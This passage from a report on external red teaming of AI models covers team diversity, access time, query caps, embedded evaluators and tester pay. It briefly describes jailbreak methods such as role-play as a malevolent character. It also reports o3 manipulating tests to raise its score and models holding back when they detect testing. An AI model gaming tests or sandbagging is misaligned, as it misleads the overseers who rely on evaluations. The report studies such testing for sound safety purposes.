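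Later work suggests that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues varied the randomness of the simulated problems and found that the advantage of diverse groups depended on it. Romaniega removed the clones, revised other assumptions and proved a theorem in which ability beats diversity. That theorem also depends on its assumptions, and Romaniega still considers diversity one important factor among several.

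For red teaming, the theorem's most important assumption is that somebody in the group can always improve on the current solution. This means the group has no shared blind spots, but a developer wants to find out whether that is true. The theorem also assumes that everyone values solutions the same way, whereas testers of societal harms often disagree about which answers are harmful. Finally, the theorem is about finding the single best solution, while a red team wants to find as many flaws as possible.

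Some attacks do resemble a relay. One tester may get a model to discuss a forbidden subject, a second may turn the reply into a workable method, and a third may find a way to repeat it. If testers report to the developer separately and never see one another's work, they can't build on one another's partial results.

### What a large crowd missed

Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, in which some testers reused a template, is a good test of whether a large group of testers can substitute for a varied one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the exercise is more useful for learning about testers than for its success rates.

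About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers' statistical analysis also found that some workers were particularly effective and others weren't. A formula that gives every worker the same chance of success would therefore be misleading.

The crowd also shared at least one large blind spot. The models had trained partly on Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to get them to write malicious programs. If each attack had independently had a one in 10,000 chance of asking for a malicious program, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 2%. More attacks of the same kind would probably not have filled this gap.

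The instructions may partly explain why workers didn't try attacks involving code. Workers had to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which suggests insults more than software. Ganguli and colleagues thought that either hiring domain experts or mentioning code in the instructions might have produced such attacks. Changing the instructions is cheaper than hiring experts, but the developer has to think of code first.

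In informal testing, a few Anthropic staff who knew the model well found another way to elicit harmful answers that was absent from the crowd's almost 39,000 attacks. When asked to play a malevolent character, the model would produce offensive answers that it might otherwise have avoided. The researchers didn't record how long the staff spent or what they missed, so this isn't a fair comparison of insiders and crowds.

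The crowd workers had trouble recognising harmful answers as well as eliciting them. Some asked about bombs or illegal drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could judge the answers. Even on a sample of ordinary attacks, reviewers agreed poorly on which ones had succeeded. Their Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

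Ganguli and colleagues collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't test whether people from different backgrounds found different harms. Their results are consistent with the argument for mixed groups, but they can't show that a more diverse crowd of the same size would have found more harms.

### New testers or more work from old ones

Bug bounties offer better data on the number of participants, because each programme records who received a reward and when. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay security researchers to report flaws in their software.

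A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs. Individual researchers, however, soon ran out of things to find. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that a researcher's tenth find in one programme was about 70 times as rare as their first. When Maillart and colleagues combined each person's finds across all the programmes, the tenth was only about 11 times as rare as the first.

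This pattern suggests that researchers hadn't simply lost interest in finding bugs. Many could find more by applying the same skills to different software. Maillart and colleagues concluded that each person has a particular combination of skills and ways of thinking, and soon runs out of bugs they can find with it in one product. They advised companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping researchers who had performed well.

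This is the strongest evidence here against always hiring the same few organisations, but it has weaknesses. Maillart and colleagues didn't know how many hours anyone worked. They also found that new programmes drew people away from old ones, so researchers may have left a programme because a new one had easier bugs and better rewards, rather than because they were stuck.

A large, badly written product may also attract more researchers because it has more bugs to find. The coverage formula gives a reason to suspect this, since it predicts diminishing returns when extra testers search the same product. In the earlier example, doubling the generalists from 12 to 24 raises the number of flaws found only from 26 to 29. A programme with twice the researchers and more than twice the bugs therefore probably differs from smaller programmes in other ways. The data also came from rewards, so researchers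 who looked and found nothing may not be counted.

AI developers can't follow this advice as freely as companies with public websites, because they have to vet newcomers and want results they can compare between models. But a developer could keep its regular evaluators and reserve a few places for people who have never tested its models. The number of weeks of access worth paying for also depends on how quickly the same testers run out of new findings.

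### Teams with different skills

The clearest comparison of teams with different skills comes from *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND. It was designed to test whether the language models of summer 2023 would help people plan a biological attack, not to compare teams. The study is old by the standards of AI, so its conclusion about those models is weak evidence about current ones.

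RAND formed 12 "red cells" of three people each. It suggested that each cell include a strategist, at least one person with experience in biology and one with experience with language models. Each cell role-played attackers in one of four scenarios, and each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on a written plan. Four cells could use only the internet, while the other eight could also use one of two language models.

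Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which penalises plans that are strong in one respect and weak in the other. One cell scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, giving a combined score of 2.37, compared with a simple average of 2.88. The cell had based its operational work on mistaken biology, so adding a biologist to a team doesn't guarantee that the biology will be right.

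Three extra cells worked on the third scenario. Two "crimson" cells had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. A "black" cell had extensive experience with language models, including jailbreaking them, but no background in biology or operations.

| Cell in the third scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: mixed skills | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
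| Crimson: operational experience | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black: language-model experience | – | – | 5.24 |

Among the 12 red cells, those with access to a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores for the three kinds of cell that used model B differed by up to four points. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition appeared to matter more than access to a model.

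These results don't clearly support the idea that mixed teams do best. The crimson cells did badly, as the coverage model would suggest, but the black cell had the highest score of all 15 despite having no biologist. Its jailbreaking skill didn't explain the score. The researchers checked the chat logs and spoke to the members, and found that the cell had read the scientific literature carefully and interpreted it well. Its success may reflect the diligence of its three members more than any particular mix of skills.

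The black cell's score is also less reliable than the others. The cell started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, compared with eight for the rest. The judges' formal discussion, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average, did not cover its plan. With a similar reduction, the black cell would still have come first in its scenario by about a point, but it would probably have lost its overall lead to a red cell that scored 5.11 in another scenario.

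The exercise had only one black cell and two crimson ones, so it can't separate the effect of a team's skills from the effect of its particular members. Even the four mixed cells that had only the internet scored between 2.99 and 4.32, though each had a different scenario. Mouton and colleagues treated such variation mainly as a nuisance and recommended using more teams and standardising their skills.

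The study also measures the quality of one plan per team, not how many different flaws a group finds. A crimson cell could score low and still notice something useful that the black cell missed, and a red team would want to know whether that happened.

### People and automated attackers

Automated red teaming changes the comparison because a program can send thousands of prompts cheaply. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system that starts with a set of harmful prompts, varies them and keeps the variations that work best. The paper reports that, on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the system found vulnerabilities at 3.9 times the rate of manual expert red teaming with the same number of queries. It found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in six categories, including 21 of high severity and 12 new attack patterns.

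The system's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the ratio depends heavily on which experts they used. Limiting both sides to the same number of queries is also somewhat artificial. A program can send queries easily, so in practice it would send many more than a person. But an expert may learn more than a program from thinking for an hour between two prompts.

The researchers' tests of separate parts of the system are more relevant to mixed groups. Without a rule requiring varied attacks, the system relied on a few templates, like the crowdworkers who kept asking for insults. It also left gaps in its coverage when it wasn't required to cover every category. An automated attacker evidently needs variety as much as a human group does. However, people chose the six categories and the initial prompts, so the system may be no better than a crowd at identifying a category that people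 left out.

A program also has to recognise a harmful answer. This one judged answers correctly 89% of the time, which is useful for sorting thousands of replies but still gets about one in nine wrong. Automated judges can do worse in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint test, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Language models and human experts disagreed materially about the answers in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

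Mouton and colleagues had another reason to doubt automation. They argued that real attackers have been creative and often depart from what planners predict, so a finite list of threats would protect only against those threats. They wrote this about biological attacks, before systems that search for new attacks had improved, but the objection still applies wherever a program gets its starting points from people.

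In the coverage formula, an automated attacker is another type of tester, and its value depends on which flaws it finds that people would miss. Suppose a program finds 90% of the societal flaws in the earlier example and none of the others. Adding it to the four specialists in each area raises the total from 24 to about 26. If the developer also replaces its four societal specialists with two more in cyber and two more in CBRN, so that each of those areas has six, the total rises to 27.

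This supports OpenAI's policy of reserving human testers for areas that benchmarks can't measure. But the calculation assumes that the developer knows the program's success rate. If the program counts only overt insults, the developer may believe it has found 90% of the societal flaws when it has found only 90% of the obvious ones. The specialists who could notice the mistake would be working elsewhere.

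### What a proper test would involve

None of these studies is a controlled trial of group composition on a current model. Ganguli and colleagues studied a single crowd, Maillart and colleagues observed people who chose their own targets, and RAND had too few unusual teams. The system that outperformed experts on gpt-oss-20b competed against them, and the researchers didn't test whether the two together would find more than either alone.

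A trial could randomly assign testers to groups with different mixes of skills, then give each group the same model, safeguards and hours. Assessors who didn't know which group wrote each report would remove duplicate findings and rate the severity of the rest. The trial would need many groups of each kind to deal with the problem in the RAND exercise. Hiring enough CBRN experts for this would be expensive, but a trial on jailbreaks or stereotypes would cost much less.

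A developer could learn something about this more cheaply by recording which tester found each flaw in the campaigns it already runs. It could then count the different flaws found by any 12 testers, and repeat this for thousands of possible groups. The counts would show whether a fifth chemist usually adds more than a first linguist. They wouldn't show what the two could find by working together, because the testers worked separately.

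## What several weeks of access make possible

In the coverage formula for mixed groups, each tester has a fixed chance of finding a flaw. In practice, that chance grows with the hours a tester spends looking, which are only part of the access period.

### Where the time goes

A tester first has to get the model running, which usually means passing security checks, opening accounts and connecting the developer's API to other software. The tester then learns how the model behaves, such as how it uses tools and what it tends to refuse. After that comes the main work of building tests that suit the model, running them, having experts score the answers, checking anything surprising and writing up the results.

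Developers can shorten the early stages. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's instructions to testers may cover the model's known abilities, its safeguards and the areas that most concern the company. For some campaigns, OpenAI has provided a platform that shows several answers side by side, next to questions for the tester. In *Early access for safety testing*, a call that closed in January 2025, it also invited outside safety researchers to start developing new evaluations early, on its next models, in addition to its formal testing and red teaming.

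When time is short, testers still have to set up the model and run tests on it, so they save time elsewhere. They reuse tests written for an older model, let another model grade the answers, or report a strange result without finding the cause.

Each shortcut has a drawback. The UK AI Security Institute needed two weeks of engineering to raise one model's cyber score, so a group with only two weeks of access would have had to accept the lower score.

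Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In that time, they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Although these researchers were investigating an incident, red-teamers with thousands of transcripts and only a few days to read them face the same problem.

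### A simple model of discovery

Suppose that a flaw takes T hours of working time to find on average, and that a tester who hasn't found it yet is equally likely to do so in any hour. The chance of finding it within t hours is then:

P(found within t hours) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

This works like the coverage formula, with extra hours in place of extra testers. The numbers below are illustrative and assume one tester who works eight hours a day, five days a week, and spends the first 16 hours on set-up.

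| Access | Hours left for testing | Chance of finding a 40-hour flaw | Chance of finding a 400-hour flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8 | 18% | 2% |
| 2 weeks | 64 | 80% | 15% |
| 3 weeks | 104 | 93% | 23% |
| 4 weeks | 144 | 97% | 30% |
| 5 weeks | 184 | 99% | 37% |

Set-up takes two days whether testers have three working days or four weeks, so a tester has 8 hours left for testing in the first case and 144 in the second. That is 18 times as much testing in a period less than seven times as long. Adding people only partly makes up for a short access period, because each tester has to spend two days on set-up. Ten testers with three days each would have 80 hours of testing between them, and the developer would have to pay for 240 hours of work. For one tester with four weeks, the developer would pay for 160 hours and get 144 hours of testing.

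After the second week, extra time mainly helps testers find the harder flaw. A single tester would need about 1,200 hours of testing, or 30 weeks, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The model also gives a rough idea of how reassuring a clean result should be. If the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular 40-hour flaw exists, a four-week test that fails to find it lowers that probability to about 3%, while a three-day test lowers it only to 45%. For a 400-hour flaw, the probability is still 41% after four weeks and hardly changes after three days.

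These figures are too optimistic in one respect, since they leave no time for scoring, checking and writing. If that work takes 40 hours, a three-day test leaves no time to look for flaws. A two-week test leaves only 24 hours, which cuts its chance of finding the 40-hour flaw from 80% to 45%.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Testers get quicker as they learn the model, then slow down as they run out of ideas, as Maillart's bug hunters did. Some testers would never find a given flaw. If half of all testers lack the language or training needed to find the 40-hour flaw, a randomly chosen tester has a 49% chance of finding it in four weeks, rather than 97%.

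Some harms also take weeks or months to appear. A developer can't study months of emotional dependence in a week by hiring more people. The novices in Hong's laboratory trial needed eight weeks for their experiments.

Nobody has measured T for most kinds of flaw, but the UK AI Security Institute's times for defeating biological safeguards give a rough idea. Defeating them took 10 minutes in one system and more than seven hours in a later one. Both times would fit into the eight working hours of the three-day test, though the second only just. Each is a single measurement, so neither is a reliable estimate of the average, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

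The institute also found that the same model could take much longer to break in biology than in other areas. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't use a model's capability to decide how long a safeguard test should last.

### How long testers actually get

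Developers seldom publish how long external red-team groups get access, but the Future of Life Institute asks them about it. The table combines the institute's late-2025 comparison with its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*.

| Model | Longest continuous access for any outside evaluator | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, 2025) | 3 to 5 weeks | Filters off |
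| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only, with reasoning visible on request |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, 2026) | 2 to 3 weeks | Filters off |
| Muse Spark (Meta, 2026) | Not given | Helpful-only |

Google's figure fell between the two editions, while OpenAI's range stayed the same. In the illustrative model, going from five weeks to three would cut the chance of finding the 400-hour flaw from 37% to 23%. But Google told the institute that it didn't consider Gemini 3.1 Pro a new flagship under its safety framework, and a smaller update may need less testing.

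The developers reported all these periods, and each is the longest that any one evaluator had, so the other groups may have had much less. The 2026 index gives no duration for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or xAI's Grok 4.1. Long access doesn't prove that testing was thorough. xAI reported the longest period, for Grok 4, but didn't name the evaluators.

Sometimes the evaluators themselves have too little time. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but decided not to evaluate it directly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had limited capacity and prioritized a longer joint pilot on automated AI research and loss of control.

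### The dispute over shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR complained that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released that month, than it had for earlier models such as o1. METR expected that o3 would have scored higher "with more elicitation effort", meaning more work on getting the best performance out of it.

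METR's statement is useful because it gives the direction of the error. A rushed capability test usually underestimates a model's abilities because the tester hasn't had time to find the best instructions and tools for it. A developer that treats such a score as the limit of what the model can do may release it with too few safeguards.

METR did notice that o3 tended to manipulate tests to raise its score. In the discovery model, this behaviour probably had a small T. METR's short test is much weaker evidence about rarer misbehaviour.

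OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety, which could be true even if testers had less time. A company can automate much of its own testing and lose little when the schedule shrinks, but an outside group will lose more because it still has to connect its software and learn the model. OpenAI could also point out that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the launch candidates, though this doesn't show how many days they spent on either.

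METR argued that even good capability testing before release is not enough to manage the risks. More weeks of access would have improved its o3 results but would not have changed that view.

### Why weeks alone aren't enough

Two groups given the same number of weeks can have very different chances of finding a flaw, because the kind of access they have affects T. The EU's code of practice for AI developers accordingly lists time alongside access, information and other resources.

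OpenAI, Google and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that they gave outside evaluators higher query quotas than ordinary customers but still capped their use, for example with a daily limit on text. Z.ai, however, said in the earlier edition of the institute's report that it had set no limits for GLM-4.6.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and a tester is limited to 1,000 attempts a day. The tester has about a 10% chance of seeing the answer in one day and about a 63% chance in ten days. Without the limit, a program might make 50,000 attempts in an afternoon and have a chance of over 99%. In this example, the tester spends most of the ten days waiting for the next day's quota.

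Better software can help a group do more within a quota. On one set of cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's best set-up reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text that a basic set-up needed. But building such software takes time, so a strict cap is even more restrictive in a short test.

Safeguards can use up time too. A biologist who wants to know what a model can do might spend a week getting past refusals, which is a job for a jailbreak specialist. With a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse, the biologist can start at once. Google gives outside testers a version without the filters relevant to their field, but the model still has the refusals it learned in training. Someone testing the finished product needs the refusals and filters in place, because those are what they are testing.

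Some testers also need to see the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the skill, or it may have recognised the test and held back. Its answer can look the same in both cases, but its reasoning may differ. OpenAI shows these traces to evaluators who need them, and Anthropic gave UK AISI full traces when the institute tested an early version of Opus 4.7 for misaligned behaviour.

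For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI says this made it easier for the institute to find weaknesses. A real attacker would normally have none of this information, so a tester who has it probably needs less time than an attacker would. That is an advantage when the aim is to fix weaknesses before release, but some testers should work without the extra information if the aim is to estimate how long the safeguards will hold.

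### Early and late versions

Developers also have to decide which version of the model to give the testers. The following table simplifies the trade-offs that Ahmad and colleagues describe for four stages.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint without safeguards | Basic abilities and unexpected risks, in time to influence later training | Harder to use, may hide abilities that appear later, and needs extra engineering to run |
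| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether refusals work, and what later training has added | Doesn't behave like the finished product |
| Nearly final model with most safeguards | Whether the wider system, including filters, holds up | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that ordinary users face |
| Released product | How the complete system works, including its links to other tools | Users have already had access |

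Early testing gives a developer more time to act on the results, but they may be out of date by the launch. A jailbreak that works during testing may fail after another month of safety training, and the model may have gained a capability it lacked when tested. Late testing gives a more accurate picture of the product but leaves little time to change it.

In the discovery model, dividing the time between two versions only slightly lowers the chance of finding a flaw present in both. Suppose a tester spends two weeks on an early version and two on a late one, with 16 hours of set-up for each. The chance of finding a 400-hour flaw present in both is 27%, compared with 30% for four weeks on a single version. If the flaw appears only in the late version, the chance is 15%, compared with zero if the tester had spent all four weeks on the early one. OpenAI gave assessors both early checkpoints and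 launch candidates of GPT-5.5, though it didn't say how they divided their time.

Even a late version may not be the one the public gets. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and hadn't mentioned them in the model card. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the same version they tested. Minor changes probably don't matter much, but readers can't judge that unless the developer describes them.

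If a model might sabotage research or break out of a test environment, employees' use is already risky, so a test that ends just before the public launch comes too late. OpenAI said that outsiders completed their safety tests of GPT-5.5 after many of OpenAI's own teams had started using the model. Meta said outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before it was in similar use within the company.

### Tests that the developer can't see

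Building good tests can take longer than running them, so a group loses a lot of work if its questions leak. Once a developer has the test prompts, those prompts may end up in a later model's training data, and that model's score would then partly measure memorization. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and developers' promises not to log their prompts. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor keeps outside testers' prompts and answers, while OpenAI offers the same on request where technically possible.

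In August 2026 Google announced a technical alternative. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders tested a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks. The partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

The model and the tests run inside a sealed computing environment in Google's cloud. Google can't see the evaluator's prompts, and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. Each side can check cryptographically that its own material has stayed private. Isaac and colleagues say that previously either the evaluator had to hand over the prompts or the developer had to hand over the weights.

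Keeping tests hidden from the developer could save evaluators time, because they could reuse the same test on several models. It might also let government bodies run sensitive tests that they couldn't share with a company.

The sealed environment is less suited to red teaming. The developer can't see a successful attack, so it can't fix the weakness until the tester reveals the prompt, which is then no longer secret. The environment also doesn't give testers more time, queries or insight into the model. For now, it is a pilot on one model from Google's smaller Flash Lite line.

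### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo adds that some of the worst risks come from models used inside the company, and that safety depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. A group with API access can't find out whether the company monitors all its agents, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument, as it was already working to become an embedded evaluator, but it's hard to dispute its point that more weeks with a final version won't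 reveal what an earlier version did during training.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an intermediate arrangement in which companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a model release was due.

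Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

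春夏冬 (2026) writes in a Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that the six members of the METR team received company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

OpenAI announced its four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro, the evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment.

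Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and whether models do so when OpenAI uses them internally. They will also check whether tests can bring out this behaviour and whether it would show in the models' reasoning.

Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will see raw reasoning traces, at least one internal-only model, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

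METR's role is smaller than it wanted. In October, it proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its arrangement would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and considers the evaluators credible, but agrees with the critics that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which several companies signed later in September, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Judging by the terms published so far, he is right that the pilots fall short, though OpenAI may still fulfil the pledge.

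Limited access to staff is a particular weakness. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, but evaluators won't know whom to ask for if they don't know about a problem. Without the restriction, an employee who knew about it might come forward.

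Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but colleagues who believe the two former employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

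More access also gives reviewers more to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports.

Six people working for four months have about 4,000 hours in total, which in the discovery model would be more than enough to find almost any 400-hour flaw. But T, the time needed to find a flaw, depends on the material being searched, and an embedded team has far more of it than a group with a chat window. A flaw that would take 40 hours to find in a hundred transcripts could take 4,000 hours in ten thousand, unless somebody inside the company can tell the team where to look.

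## How payment and contracts affect the testers and their findings

A team that relies on a company's staff to tell it where to look also relies on the company for access, usually for permission to publish, and often for money. Developers pay some experts by the hour and some organisations a fixed fee for an agreed piece of work. They also give testers free use of the model or offer prizes for particular findings, and they pay some testers nothing.

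### What each form of payment rewards

Hourly pay suits slow searches because testers earn the same whether or not they find a jailbreak. They can spend an afternoon on an unlikely idea without losing income. They also have little financial reason to hurry.

A fixed fee gives a firm a reason to stop once it has run the tests in its contract, because each extra day reduces its profit. If the model does something odd on the last afternoon, the firm has to investigate at its own expense or ask for more money.

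Free use of the model, usually through API credits, helps a group that sends thousands of automated prompts. But a charity whose main cost is staff time can't pay salaries with credits.

Prizes reward testers for flaws they can demonstrate. Developers advertise these prizes, but the fees in fixed contracts are seldom public. The Financial Times did report an hourly rate for the people who tested GPT-4.

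| Date | Who paid | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b | $500,000 in total prizes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | First universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biological safeguards | $25,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Beating a set of safeguards in a public contest | $55,000 between four people |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Expert testing of GPT-4 | About $100 an hour |
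| 2021 | Twitter | Best demonstration of bias in its image-cropping algorithm | $3,500 |

Anthropic estimated that the 339 people in its contest spent about 3,700 hours on it. The prizes therefore averaged about $15 an hour, and 335 people won nothing. Some probably took part for fun or reputation, but few specialists could do this for a living.

The discovery model for access time also shows which flaws a prize will encourage people to look for. If a flaw takes T hours to find on average, a prize of V dollars makes each hour of searching worth V/T. Rivals make the contest end sooner, but they don't change the value of an hour's search while the contest is open. To match $100 an hour, a developer has to offer $4,000 for a 40-hour flaw and $40,000 for a 400-hour one. If there is a 50% chance that the harder flaw exists, the prize has to start at $80,000.

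A flat prize therefore favours flaws that people can find quickly. It also leaves the tester with the risk of working unpaid. Somebody who spends 100 hours looking for a flaw that takes 400 hours to find on average has a 78% chance of finding nothing, even if the flaw exists and nobody else is looking for it. At $100 an hour, the same person would have earned $10,000.

Prizes also suit societal harms badly because success is hard to define. OpenAI could define success in the GPT-5 contest as getting the model to answer a fixed list of biology questions. It would be much harder to write a prize rule for showing that a model gives slightly worse careers advice to people with certain names, because no single answer proves the pattern.

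Contests without a fixed list of questions are harder to run but possible, as Twitter's showed. The company gave entrants a scoring guide for harms, and the winner showed that the algorithm preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. A panel judged the entries in the gpt-oss contest, which also allowed for findings more complicated than a single jailbreak. But panels take time and their members may disagree, so a contest with a fixed list of questions is easier for a developer to run.

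Unpaid work limits who can take part. Emma, the academic who didn't need the money, could have tested models without pay, but a freelance translator with the same free month probably couldn't. A developer that recruits volunteers will tend to get people with salaries, savings or a sponsor, even if it invites a wide range of people to apply.

### Whether higher pay improves the work

The best-known experiments on this question used much simpler work than red teaming. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied the pay of online workers who put traffic photographs in order or searched for words in puzzles. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. The payment scheme mattered more than the amount. In the word puzzles, paying for each finished puzzle produced better work, at lower cost, than paying for each word.

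In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues tested bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved quality in some tasks, such as proofreading, but not in others. The researchers concluded that a bonus helps only if people can do the task better by trying harder.

Higher pay probably helps testers find jailbreaks, since a persistent tester can try more ideas. It probably doesn't help them judge whether a synthesis route for a nerve agent would work, because a bonus won't give a tester the necessary knowledge of chemistry. The Anthropic crowdworkers who reused a template are a good example of pay increasing the quantity of work.

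These experiments also measured the effect of pay on people who had already agreed to do low-paid online work. A developer that offers more may attract better applicants, even if each of them would have worked just as hard for less. This could matter a lot when recruiting virologists, who have other uses for their time.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied the pay of AI red-teamers and measured what they found. Without one, a developer can't know whether doubling the fee would produce better findings or just more of them.

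### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The more serious worry is that testers paid by a developer will report what it wants to hear. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who sent their readings to the state regulator.

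*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this system. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a different arrangement, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the readings at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

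Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it didn't. The difference held among auditors who worked under both systems at once, so it wasn't merely the result of choosing more honest auditors.

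The plants also cleaned up. Pollution in the treated group fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions.

The researchers made the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one had contributed. The central fee also covered the cost of a proper audit, whereas plants in the ordinary system often paid less than that. AI testing has adopted few of these changes.

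| Change in Gujarat | Closest practice in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | None; developers choose their own testers |
| Fixed fees from a central fund | Taxes pay for government institutes, and donations pay for METR |
| Repeat readings by independent engineers | Several groups sometimes test the same area, but nobody rechecks a random sample of their results |
| Pay linked to accuracy | None |

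Random assignment would be difficult when only a few organisations can run a given test. A central fund looks more practical. Developers already pool money through the Frontier Model Forum, which co-funded the laboratory trial that Google considered for Gemini 3 Pro. A similar fund could pay for routine testing.

The Gujarat results may overstate the danger for ordinary red teaming. Plant owners wanted only a reading below the limit from an audit, but a developer usually wants its red team to find failures, because a jailbreak does much less harm if the developer hears about it privately before launch than if it reads about it in the newspapers afterwards.

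A red-team firm has a weaker incentive to report serious problems when the result will be public or will decide whether the developer can release the model. A firm that privately tells its client about 40 jailbreaks has done a good job and may get another contract. If it announces that the model could help somebody make a weapon, the client may look for a different evaluator next time.

### Financial ties between developers and testers

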